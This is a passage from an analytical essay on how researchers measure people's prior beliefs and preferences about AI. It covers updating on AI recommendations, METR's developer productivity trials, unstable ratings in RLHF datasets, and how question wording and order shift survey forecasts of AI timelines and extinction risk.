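On the first trial, then, the Bayesian step is the step the participant said she would take. Over all the trials, participants moved 0.52 points for every point they should have moved under Bayes' rule. They may have been slow to learn, but they may also have overstated how strongly they would react. Many hypothetical answers failed basic checks, such as whether the estimate after a success was higher than the one after a failure. The strictest screening left 3,430 revisions, but looser screening kept up to 6,560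 and gave nearly the same result, between 0.47 and 0.49.

People's first estimates in each task also reflected their impression of the AI from the previous task, and its actual accuracy on that task had no further effect. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation went with a first estimate 8.4 points higher. A measured prior about travel planning therefore partly reflected the person's impression of the AI in the grammar task and their general trust in machines.

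Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, ran a longer experiment with a simpler task. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) In each of 160 rounds, participants looked at a photo of a face and estimated the chance that the person was over 21. An AI then recommended either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The first and second estimates were equally likely to determine a $6 bonus, so participants had a reason to take both seriously. The slider they used had no preset value, to limit anchoring.

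The 377 participants produced 60,252 pairs of answers, and 78.6% of the second answers were the same as the first. The revisions varied widely. The table shows how participants responded to a recommendation of "More likely Over 21". The last column gives the Bayes' rule results for first answers of 2.5%, 45% and 95%, given that the AI made this recommendation for about 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21.

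| First answer | Average move towards "over 21" | Move under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | 29 points | 4 points |
| 40–50% | 8 points | 24 points |
| 90% or more | under 1 point | 3 points |

Under Bayes' rule, someone who is nearly certain should barely revise their belief and someone who is unsure should revise it a lot, but participants did the reverse. The Bayesian figures are based on the assumption that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participants' own. That probably isn't true, because the same faces can be hard for both, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

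Regression to the mean could explain some of the change in people's answers. But people with extreme first answers hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, so a second look alone wasn't enough to change their answers. The AI's disagreement might still have prompted people to check the photo again and catch their own errors.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule fit the average answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a person keeps her estimate if it already agrees with the recommendation, as when she said 70% and the AI recommends "over 21". If she said 2.5%, she moves part of the way to 50%, the nearest estimate that doesn't contradict the AI. The researchers estimated that people keep 44% of the weight on their first answer, so the rule predicts a new estimate of 0.44 × 2.5 + 0.56 × 50 = 29%. The actual average was 32%. The rule is less accurate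 for people who start at 45%. It predicts a move of about 3 points, but they moved about 8.

This suggests that many of the unchanged answers were reasonable, because the AI had told people something they already believed. But that doesn't explain all of them, since about 8.5% of participants never changed an answer in 160 rounds. The researchers also reminded people in every round that they didn't have to revise, which probably made it easier to keep their first answer.

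Telling people more about the AI made little difference. Half the participants learned that it was right about 76% of the time and saw its accuracy for people over and under 21. They revised their answers in the same pattern as everyone else. At the end, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among participants who had received no information.

Asking for estimates first lets researchers measure how much people's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's recommendation. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the recommendation and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most people would have done better to copy it. However, no comparison group revised its estimates without seeing a recommendation, so part of the 4.4-point gain could have come from having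 a second try.

### When two answers agree and both are wrong

Participants in these experiments saw clear evidence soon after their first answer, but people who use AI at work often have to rely on impressions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task.

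Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers' belief moved only 4 points towards a measured result that was 43 points away, a learning rate of about 0.09. This rate exaggerates their stubbornness, because they gave their second answer without seeing the measured result. They also did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't compare the two on the same task. They may have kept their second answer close to their forecast because they anchored on it or wanted to agree with it, but the trial can't show how much this mattered because it had no group that skipped the forecast.

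Without the time measurements, a researcher who asked the developers only afterwards would have wrongly reported a 20% time saving. A researcher who also asked them beforehand might have been even more confident in that result, because the developers' experience seemed to confirm what they had expected.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many were using AI agents that can carry out whole tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown. They run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

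METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the trial measured, because developers' expectations had begun to affect who took part and which tasks they submitted or completed. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

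METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran an agent in the background while working on something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR considers the new results only very weak evidence of how much the effect of AI changed, although its conversations with developers suggest that AI was saving them more time in early 2026 than a year earlier.

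In the first trial, developers' expectations were wrong but didn't stop METR from measuring the effect of AI. In the second, the people with the highest expectations were the most likely to decline to take part or to withhold the tasks where AI would help most. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably lead more of the enthusiasts to decline.

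Asking people to recall what AI did for them in the past isn't a substitute for asking them at the time. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. They gave the March 2025 figure from memory more than a year later, so it may reflect what they had since come to believe about how fast AI has improved.

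METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in that survey. METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual speed. That's plausible, but without earlier answers from the same staff, it's hard to tell whether the findings made them more cautious or they had always been more sceptical than other respondents.

### A talk about human extinction

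Unlike estimates of how long a task took, estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction can't be checked against a measurement. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

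Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered an anonymous poll both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median overstates the change for most people, because the median can only move from the midpoint of one answer range to the midpoint of another. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

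People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

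Before the talk, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates of the risk. Afterwards, less familiar people gave higher estimates. If the researchers had surveyed people only after the talk, they might have concluded that newcomers generally worry more about AI than experts do.

Bayes' rule would predict this pattern if newcomers had weaker priors. But the poll asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just heard a lot of new arguments might have decided she'd known very little before. The expert group is also tiny, and its average fell because two people changed their answers.

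All 89 people attended the same event, so the study has no comparison group. Some might have raised their estimates after an hour of thinking about extinction, whatever the speaker argued. A control group that answered the same questions before and after a different talk about AI would help separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an evening on the topic.

A control group wouldn't show whether people were persuaded or were being polite. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, though the poll's anonymity should have reduced it. They also note that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that those people's beliefs really changed. This is some evidence, but people who want to please the speaker might also report more confidence.

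Only 89 people answered both polls, while 40 answered only the first and 24 only the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second poll, the results from the 89 would overstate how persuasive it was. Comparing the first answers of the 40 with those of the 89 would show whether the 40 had started out more sceptical, but not how they reacted to the talk.

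This audience wasn't typical, and even a perfect control group wouldn't change that. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50%. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, the median was 5%, although the researchers weren't told to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded. A less interested audience might have changed its estimates less because it was less open to the argument, or more because people who start at 5% have more room to raise their estimates than people who start at 90%.

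## Do people have settled preferences before they see any output?

The calculations so far assume that people have a prior and that a question can measure it, even if imprecisely. That's reasonable when a programmer forecasts how much time AI will save her, but less obviously reasonable when the question is about values. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion will still move a slider if a survey asks her to, and her answer will look the same as one from someone who has held a firm view for years. If she answers differently after talking to the chatbot, a researcher might conclude that she changed her mind, even though she had no view beforehand.

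### Why people answer the same question differently

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which compared the answers that the same Americans gave to political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues many people switched sides, yet overall opinion barely moved. Answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, more of them should have switched over the longer period.

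Converse concluded that many of the people who switched had no opinion and were picking a side at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice, and that 400 have a fixed opinion while 600 guess. About 300 of the guessers will switch, and the other 300 will give the same answer twice by chance. About 70% of people will therefore appear consistent, although only 40% have an opinion.

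It's hard to prove just by repeating the question that people are guessing. Suppose instead that all 1,000 people have a real opinion, but the question is so vague that they contradict their own opinion 18% of the time. About 300 will still switch answers when the question is repeated. Asking a third time doesn't help, because about 550 people will give the same answer all three times under either explanation.

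The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether ratings of AI output reflect real preferences, summarises the evidence. For example, people may choose option A over option B but then give B the higher numerical rating. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing.

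John Zaller, another political scientist, proposed in 1992 that people hold many considerations, some of them conflicting, and answer from the ones that come to mind. Suppose someone has ten thoughts about whether chatbots should add safety warnings, seven in favour and three against. If she answers from whichever thought occurs to her first, she'll favour warnings 70% of the time, and if asked twice, she'll give the same answer only 58% of the time. Her views haven't changed between the two questions, and asking her many times would reveal that she favours warnings 70% of the time.

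These accounts predict different patterns when researchers repeat a question:

| What the person has | Same question again | Same question, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Changes at random | Changes at random |
| A preference constructed on the spot | Similar answer if the context is similar | Shifts with the wording |
| Mixed considerations | Varies around a stable average | The average shifts if the wording brings different considerations to mind |
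| A settled preference | Same answer, apart from slips | Same answer, apart from slips |

The middle two rows are hard to separate in practice, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat Zaller's account as part of the research on constructed preferences.

### Looking for missing preferences in AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers use people's ratings to train a "reward model" that predicts which outputs people will prefer, then train an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If some of the ratings are non-attitudes, the system learns partly from guesses.

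They propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and checking whether a person's ratings of related items fit together. All four tests miss people who consistently mean different things by the same word. One rater may use "helpful" to mean informative, while another uses it to mean comforting. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes human evaluators who gave the same score to a chatbot's answer about AI in Portuguese schools but explained the score differently, so even unanimous ratings don't show that people want the same thing.

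Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated two very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

A robustness check in the same paper gives a rate of 54.9%, based on 43,933 pairs. That count may include different replies to the same prompt, which people can rate differently without being inconsistent. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four replies from different models, which would produce up to 48,066 such pairs. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 44 had exactly the same prompt, reply and model.

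The researchers sorted these 44 cases into four types:

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
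| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The Kanye West reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. The greeting is harder to explain, because few people have strong feelings about "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

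But the researchers relied on their own judgement to sort the cases, including about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They judged that nobody could have one about greetings and other pleasantries, so it isn't surprising that they classed all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes.

PRISM's design suggests other explanations too. Participants saw several replies side by side, so the same greeting could look better next to a broken reply than next to a good one. Scores also cluster at 50, where the slider stayed if nobody moved it. Three of the published examples pair a 50 with a score above 90, and those 50s may not be ratings. The task took 70 minutes on average, so the repeated ratings probably came minutes apart. A real change of mind is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell which kind of noise was responsible.

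### Inconsistent judgements of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

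The average ratings for the reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, which suggests that one wording sounded more alarming. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49. An alarming phrase should push most people in the same direction, so these differences look more like noise. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the data can't show how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same.

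A follow-up survey by the same researchers was too small to settle this, with only 15 participants and two pairs of reworded prompts. The wording made a statistically significant difference for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points. Yet the average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, which is hard to reconcile with so few people changing their ratings by 15 points or more.

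To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each person and each type of harm, such as self-harm or invasion of privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within that type / expected variance for the same number of their ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings of privacy prompts, for example, varied as much as a random selection of their ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half.

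This figure is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves, although Ghafouri and colleagues' abstract presents it as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. If both halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

They also report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and used a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together, those 28 changes would be about 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the reported figure combines the two groups in this way, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about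 11% of verdicts. Some verdicts would also change between any two random panels of five, because people disagree about borderline prompts.

A bigger problem is that the ratio counts careful distinctions as inconsistency. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in severity, so someone who rates one at 20 and the other at 80 may be paying close attention. A strict rater who gives every privacy prompt 100 gets a ratio of zero. This could explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings, so filtering out "inconsistent" people might remove a more permissive point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

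### Can unstable preferences still be useful?

One reply to these concerns is that preferences don't have to be stable to be informative. Random utility models assume that each option has some underlying value to a person, plus noise that varies from one choice to the next. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is common in RLHF, the chance of choosing A over B is:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the values of the two options. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a value gap of about 1.1, while someone who chooses it 90% of the time has a gap of about 2.2. A single choice gives little information about the size of the gap, so estimating it takes many choices.

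Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences. They think that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. But they object that the model also treats guesses, and responses to irrelevant features such as wording, as if they revealed underlying values.

I expect pure guessing to be the less damaging of these two problems. Suppose 60% of raters choose A 90% of the time and the other 40% guess. A will win 74% of comparisons, so a reward model will underestimate how strongly the first group prefers A but will still rank A above B. The result is worse if the guessers follow a pattern. If people with real views are evenly split and the guessers tend to pick the longer reply, the longer reply will win most comparisons.

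### What people said they wanted in PRISM

Before talking to any model, PRISM participants scored the importance of attributes such as factuality and safety, and wrote two to five sentences of instructions for an ideal AI. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked them how well their highest-rated model had performed on the same attributes and how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

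The two sets of scores from after the conversations were strongly correlated with each other, except for safety, but only weakly correlated with the scores from the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in general terms, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. They may care about safety but find that none of the replies seem safe, or they may have a conversation about recipes, where safety never comes up. In the last two cases, a person could have a settled preference that doesn't show in their ratings.

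The weak correlations are also partly a matter of statistics. Most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average scores of 86 to 89, so there was little variation for later ratings to match. Noise weakens correlations further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the true correlation were 0.6 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.33. PRISM asked the survey questions once, so nobody knows how reliable those answers were. The strong correlation between the later scores may be too high, since people gave them one after the other about the same conversation.

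Some participants clearly arrived with preferences. Of the 1,500, 332 filled in an optional box for other behaviours they cared about. Some wanted short answers, some wanted an AI that would challenge their views, some wanted it to sound human, and others wanted it never to pretend to be human. People with no opinion would probably have left the box empty. However, 84% of participants had already used language models, either directly or inside other products, so many of their preferences may have come from output they saw before the study.

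### Criteria that change during grading

People who evaluate AI systems for a living often can't say in advance exactly what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied developers who were grading language model outputs and found that the developers kept revising their criteria as they graded. The researchers called this "criteria drift" and compared it to a teacher adjusting a marking scheme after reading more students' work.

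For example, a programmer might begin with the rule that a coding assistant must write correct code. After reading 20 answers, she adds that it shouldn't rewrite functions she didn't ask about. She may have always wanted this but never needed to say so, because no human colleague had done it. Her earlier grades don't account for the new rule, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that people may need to regrade outputs after changing their criteria. They also found that some criteria depended on the prompt and model, so a new model could make the criteria drift again.

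People don't always improve their criteria by revising them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a study in which domain experts and lay users wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs. Some themes became less common afterwards, possibly because the examples narrowed people's attention. A doctor who had listed "mentions drug interactions" might drop it after reading ten answers in which no interactions were relevant, even though she would still care about it when one was. The study raises but doesn't resolve the question of how much of the change is real criteria drift and how much is a response to those particular outputs.

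Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether experts' judgements stay the same over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one written by humans. A median of 23 days later, the researchers rated a new set of ideas with the same human-written idea hidden among them.

The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall drift. Individual ratings were much less stable, with a reliability of 0.59. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

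The number of days between the two ratings made no detectable difference. As in Converse's surveys, this pattern looks more like noise than a gradual change in standards, despite the paper's title.

The importance of each criterion was more stable. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that researchers changed how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility in their overall scores. A scientist can consistently care about clarity and still be unsure how clear a particular idea is, and clarity was the least reliably rated of the eight qualities. This suggests that asking about priorities could sometimes be more informative than asking for a single rating of an output, although the weak correlations in PRISM show that it depends on the question.

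Zhang and colleagues also used the first set of ratings to tune the AI system that selected the ideas. The new ideas appeared better, but the gain disappeared after they corrected for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. They take this as a warning against tuning a system to ratings collected at a single time. I find this less convincing than the reliability results, because the correction relied on one idea per person and on an average shift that could have been zero.

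### Learning, discovery or noise

A person may state different preferences before and after seeing an AI system's output for at least three reasons. She may have learned a fact that bears on what she wants, discovered something about her own tastes, or given two noisy answers. The difference looks the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence to tell which one applies.

Noise is the easiest to measure because it also affects people who see nothing new. Suppose the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points in an unexposed group and 20 points in an exposed group. If the noise is the same in both groups and unrelated to any real changes, the real changes have a standard deviation of √(20² − 15²), or about 13 points. This method works even if the average change is zero, but it doesn't show which people changed.

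For rating tasks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, far more than most studies of people's priors could include. An "I don't know" option is cheaper and lets people without an opinion say so.

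To tell whether a preference changed because of learning, researchers can ask about the relevant facts as well as the preference. For example, a programmer might want long explanations because she thinks they make errors easier to spot. After using an assistant for a week, she finds that they don't, and now prefers short ones. If learning explains her new preference, her belief about errors should have changed too, and telling other people the same fact without showing them any output should change their preferences in a similar way.

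If her beliefs about the facts stayed the same, she may have discovered that she finds long explanations tedious. If so, that preference should last for weeks, apply to other models, and affect which assistant she chooses when she isn't rating anything. If she instead constructed the preference from the examples in front of her, it is more likely to change with the next set.

Researchers could test this by randomly showing some people long-winded replies and others terse ones, then asking both groups what they want from an assistant. A difference at that point wouldn't prove much, because people who have seen only terse replies haven't had a chance to find out they dislike long ones. Each group should then see the other set and answer again. If people are discovering their own tastes, the two groups should now want much the same thing on average, but if they're constructing preferences from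 recent examples, each group will react against whatever it saw last.

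## How far do wording, order and answer format move the first answer?

People who form a preference on the spot are easily swayed by how researchers ask for it. But the way a question is asked also sways people who know the subject well. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers forecast when machines would outperform people at everything. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about tasks, and by 2116 when it was about occupations.

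A person's answer can also depend on which questions came before it and on whether she clicks a button, drags a slider or types a number. If researchers treat that answer as her prior, the distortion also affects whatever they calculate from it.

### Earlier questions

In 1948, American interviewers asked people whether the United States should let communist newspaper reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and 37% said yes. When the interviewers first asked whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters in, 73% said yes to the communist reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and compared the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In 1980, 55% said yes to the communist reporters when that question came first and 75% when it came second.

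People asked only about communist reporters can answer from their feelings about communism. But if they have just said that Russia should admit American reporters, refusing communist reporters the same access looks unfair. Question order also affects answers about American reporters. In 1980, 82% of people thought Russia should admit them when asked that question first, but only 64% did when asked about communist reporters first.

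Survey researchers call it assimilation when an earlier question pulls the next answer towards it, and contrast when it pushes the next answer away. David Moore (2002), who worked on the Gallup poll, reported both in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*. The polls asked about two politicians in a row, in random order. The table shows how many people called each one honest and trustworthy:

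| Politician | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Al Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Newt Gingrich | 41% | 33% |
| Bob Dole | 60% | 64% |

Gore was rated 18 points higher than Clinton among people who hadn't yet been asked about the other man, but only 3 points higher among people who had. This narrowing is called assimilation. For Gingrich and Dole, the gap grew from 19 points to 31, which is called contrast.

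The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed an explanation in 1992. If people count what an earlier question brought to mind as part of the thing they are now judging, their answer moves towards it. If they treat it as something separate, they compare the two and their answer moves away. In one of their experiments, some German participants first thought about a politician involved in a scandal. They then trusted politicians in general less, because that group included him, but trusted other individual politicians more, because those politicians looked good by comparison.

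Moore's results fit this account if voters saw Clinton and Gore as a team and Gingrich and Dole as two separate people. That's plausible, since Clinton and Gore had run for office together, but it's also an easy explanation to find once the results are known. If the results had been reversed, someone could have explained them by pointing out that Gingrich and Dole belonged to the same party.

Suppose a survey asks people how worried they are about AI inventing facts, leaking private data and helping scammers, and then asks how much they trust AI. People will probably report less trust, because these harms are things AI does and so count in their judgement of it. If the survey instead asks how much they trust one particular assistant, the direction of the effect is less clear. People may assume that the assistant has the same faults, or they may see the harms as other products' failures and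 rate this one higher.

This can distort the results of a before-and-after study, because researchers often ask about "AI" beforehand and "this assistant" afterwards. Suppose that without the harms questions, people would rate their trust at 50 out of 100 both times. The harms questions lower their trust in AI to 42. After a demonstration in which the assistant makes none of those mistakes, they rate it 56 because it compares well with what they had been worrying about. The study would report a 14-point gain in trust, even though the demonstration would have had no effect without the harms questions.

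Something similar could happen in surveys about the risk of extinction. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey of AI researchers, explains that half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks, including misinformation, inequality and AI that helps authoritarian rulers, before any question mentioned extinction. Rating these risks first might have made people more worried, or made extinction seem far-fetched by comparison. The FAQ doesn't compare the two halves, but the anonymised answers are public, so another researcher may be able to.

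### Tasks and occupations

The difference between 2047 and 2116 is surprising because the two questions describe almost the same thing. One group of 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when this would be true of every occupation. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what would be adopted. Researchers were assigned to a question at random, so it's unlikely that one group simply contained more optimists.

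The gap persists in the latest edition. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
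| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Relative to how far away the dates are, the wording matters as much as ever. In 2022, the date for occupations was 3.7 times as far away as the date for tasks (142 years against 38). The ratio was 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024. The gap in years has nearly halved, but both dates have also moved closer to the present, so the smaller gap may not mean that researchers are becoming more consistent.

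Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities, including an order effect. Before researchers answered the question about all occupations, they estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery may feel that full automation is a long way off. The question about tasks had no such examples before it.

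The 69-year gap may also exist because only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A researcher who expects a war or a long economic collapse could therefore give a later date for occupations without contradicting herself. But disruption would have to be very likely and very long-lasting to account for most of the gap.

People may also have understood the questions differently. "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does, or people may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace their workers. A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the occupations estimate as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question excluded deployment. If analysts who study these forecasts read it that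 way, some respondents probably did too.

Researchers could test these explanations by varying one feature at a time. They could ask some people about all occupations without asking about surgeons first, or add the assumption about science to both questions. Until someone does, it's hard to know which date is closer to what researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions. In the pooled results, the median expert gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is a reasonable summary of the answers, but some of its width comes from the questionnaire rather than the experts' uncertainty about AI.

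The survey also varied how people expressed their forecasts. Half named the years by which they would give machines a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. The other half estimated the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. Perhaps people who see a fixed date start from "probably not by then" and don't adjust far enough. Grace and colleagues can't tell which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

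The answers to these two versions differ by 17 years, which is more than the 13 years the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If the first survey had asked only for probabilities and the second only for years, the effect of the format change could have been mistaken for a large change of opinion.

The occupations date also depends partly on how the survey combines answers. Each researcher supplied three points. The survey team drew a smooth curve through them, then averaged everyone's curves. People who gave probabilities usually considered dates no more than 50 years ahead. A forecast of 2116 was 93 years ahead, so their contribution to it depends on how the curve continues after their last answer.

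### One risk, three questions

Small changes in wording also affected estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists three versions of the question, each of which went to a different group of researchers:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
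| AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causing this outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing this outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances might cause extinction. Terrorists might also use an obedient AI to design a virus. The control question should therefore have produced a lower estimate than the general one, but it produced a higher one. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Each person answered only one version, so no one gave contradictory answers. But researchers who asked the general question before an event and the control question after it would have mistaken the difference for a rise in concern.

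The medians make the difference look larger than it is. People tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share change their answers. The same caution applies to the latest survey, where Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled to 10% but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Karger and colleagues got a more extreme result in a 2023 experiment, which AI Impacts discusses in its FAQ. They gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn a 5% chance into about 1 in 20 million.

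AI Impacts doubts that the usual answers are that inflated. If someone's real estimate were 1 in a million and they felt they had to enter a whole percentage, they would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI also give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who haven't, even though they have had more time to notice if the risk were tiny. These are good arguments, but they don't show that 5% is accurate. The experiment also changed the answer format and added the lightning example at the same time. The example could have anchored people's answers even if they had answered in percentages, so the result doesn't show how much the "1 in X" format contributed.

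### Buttons, sliders and text boxes

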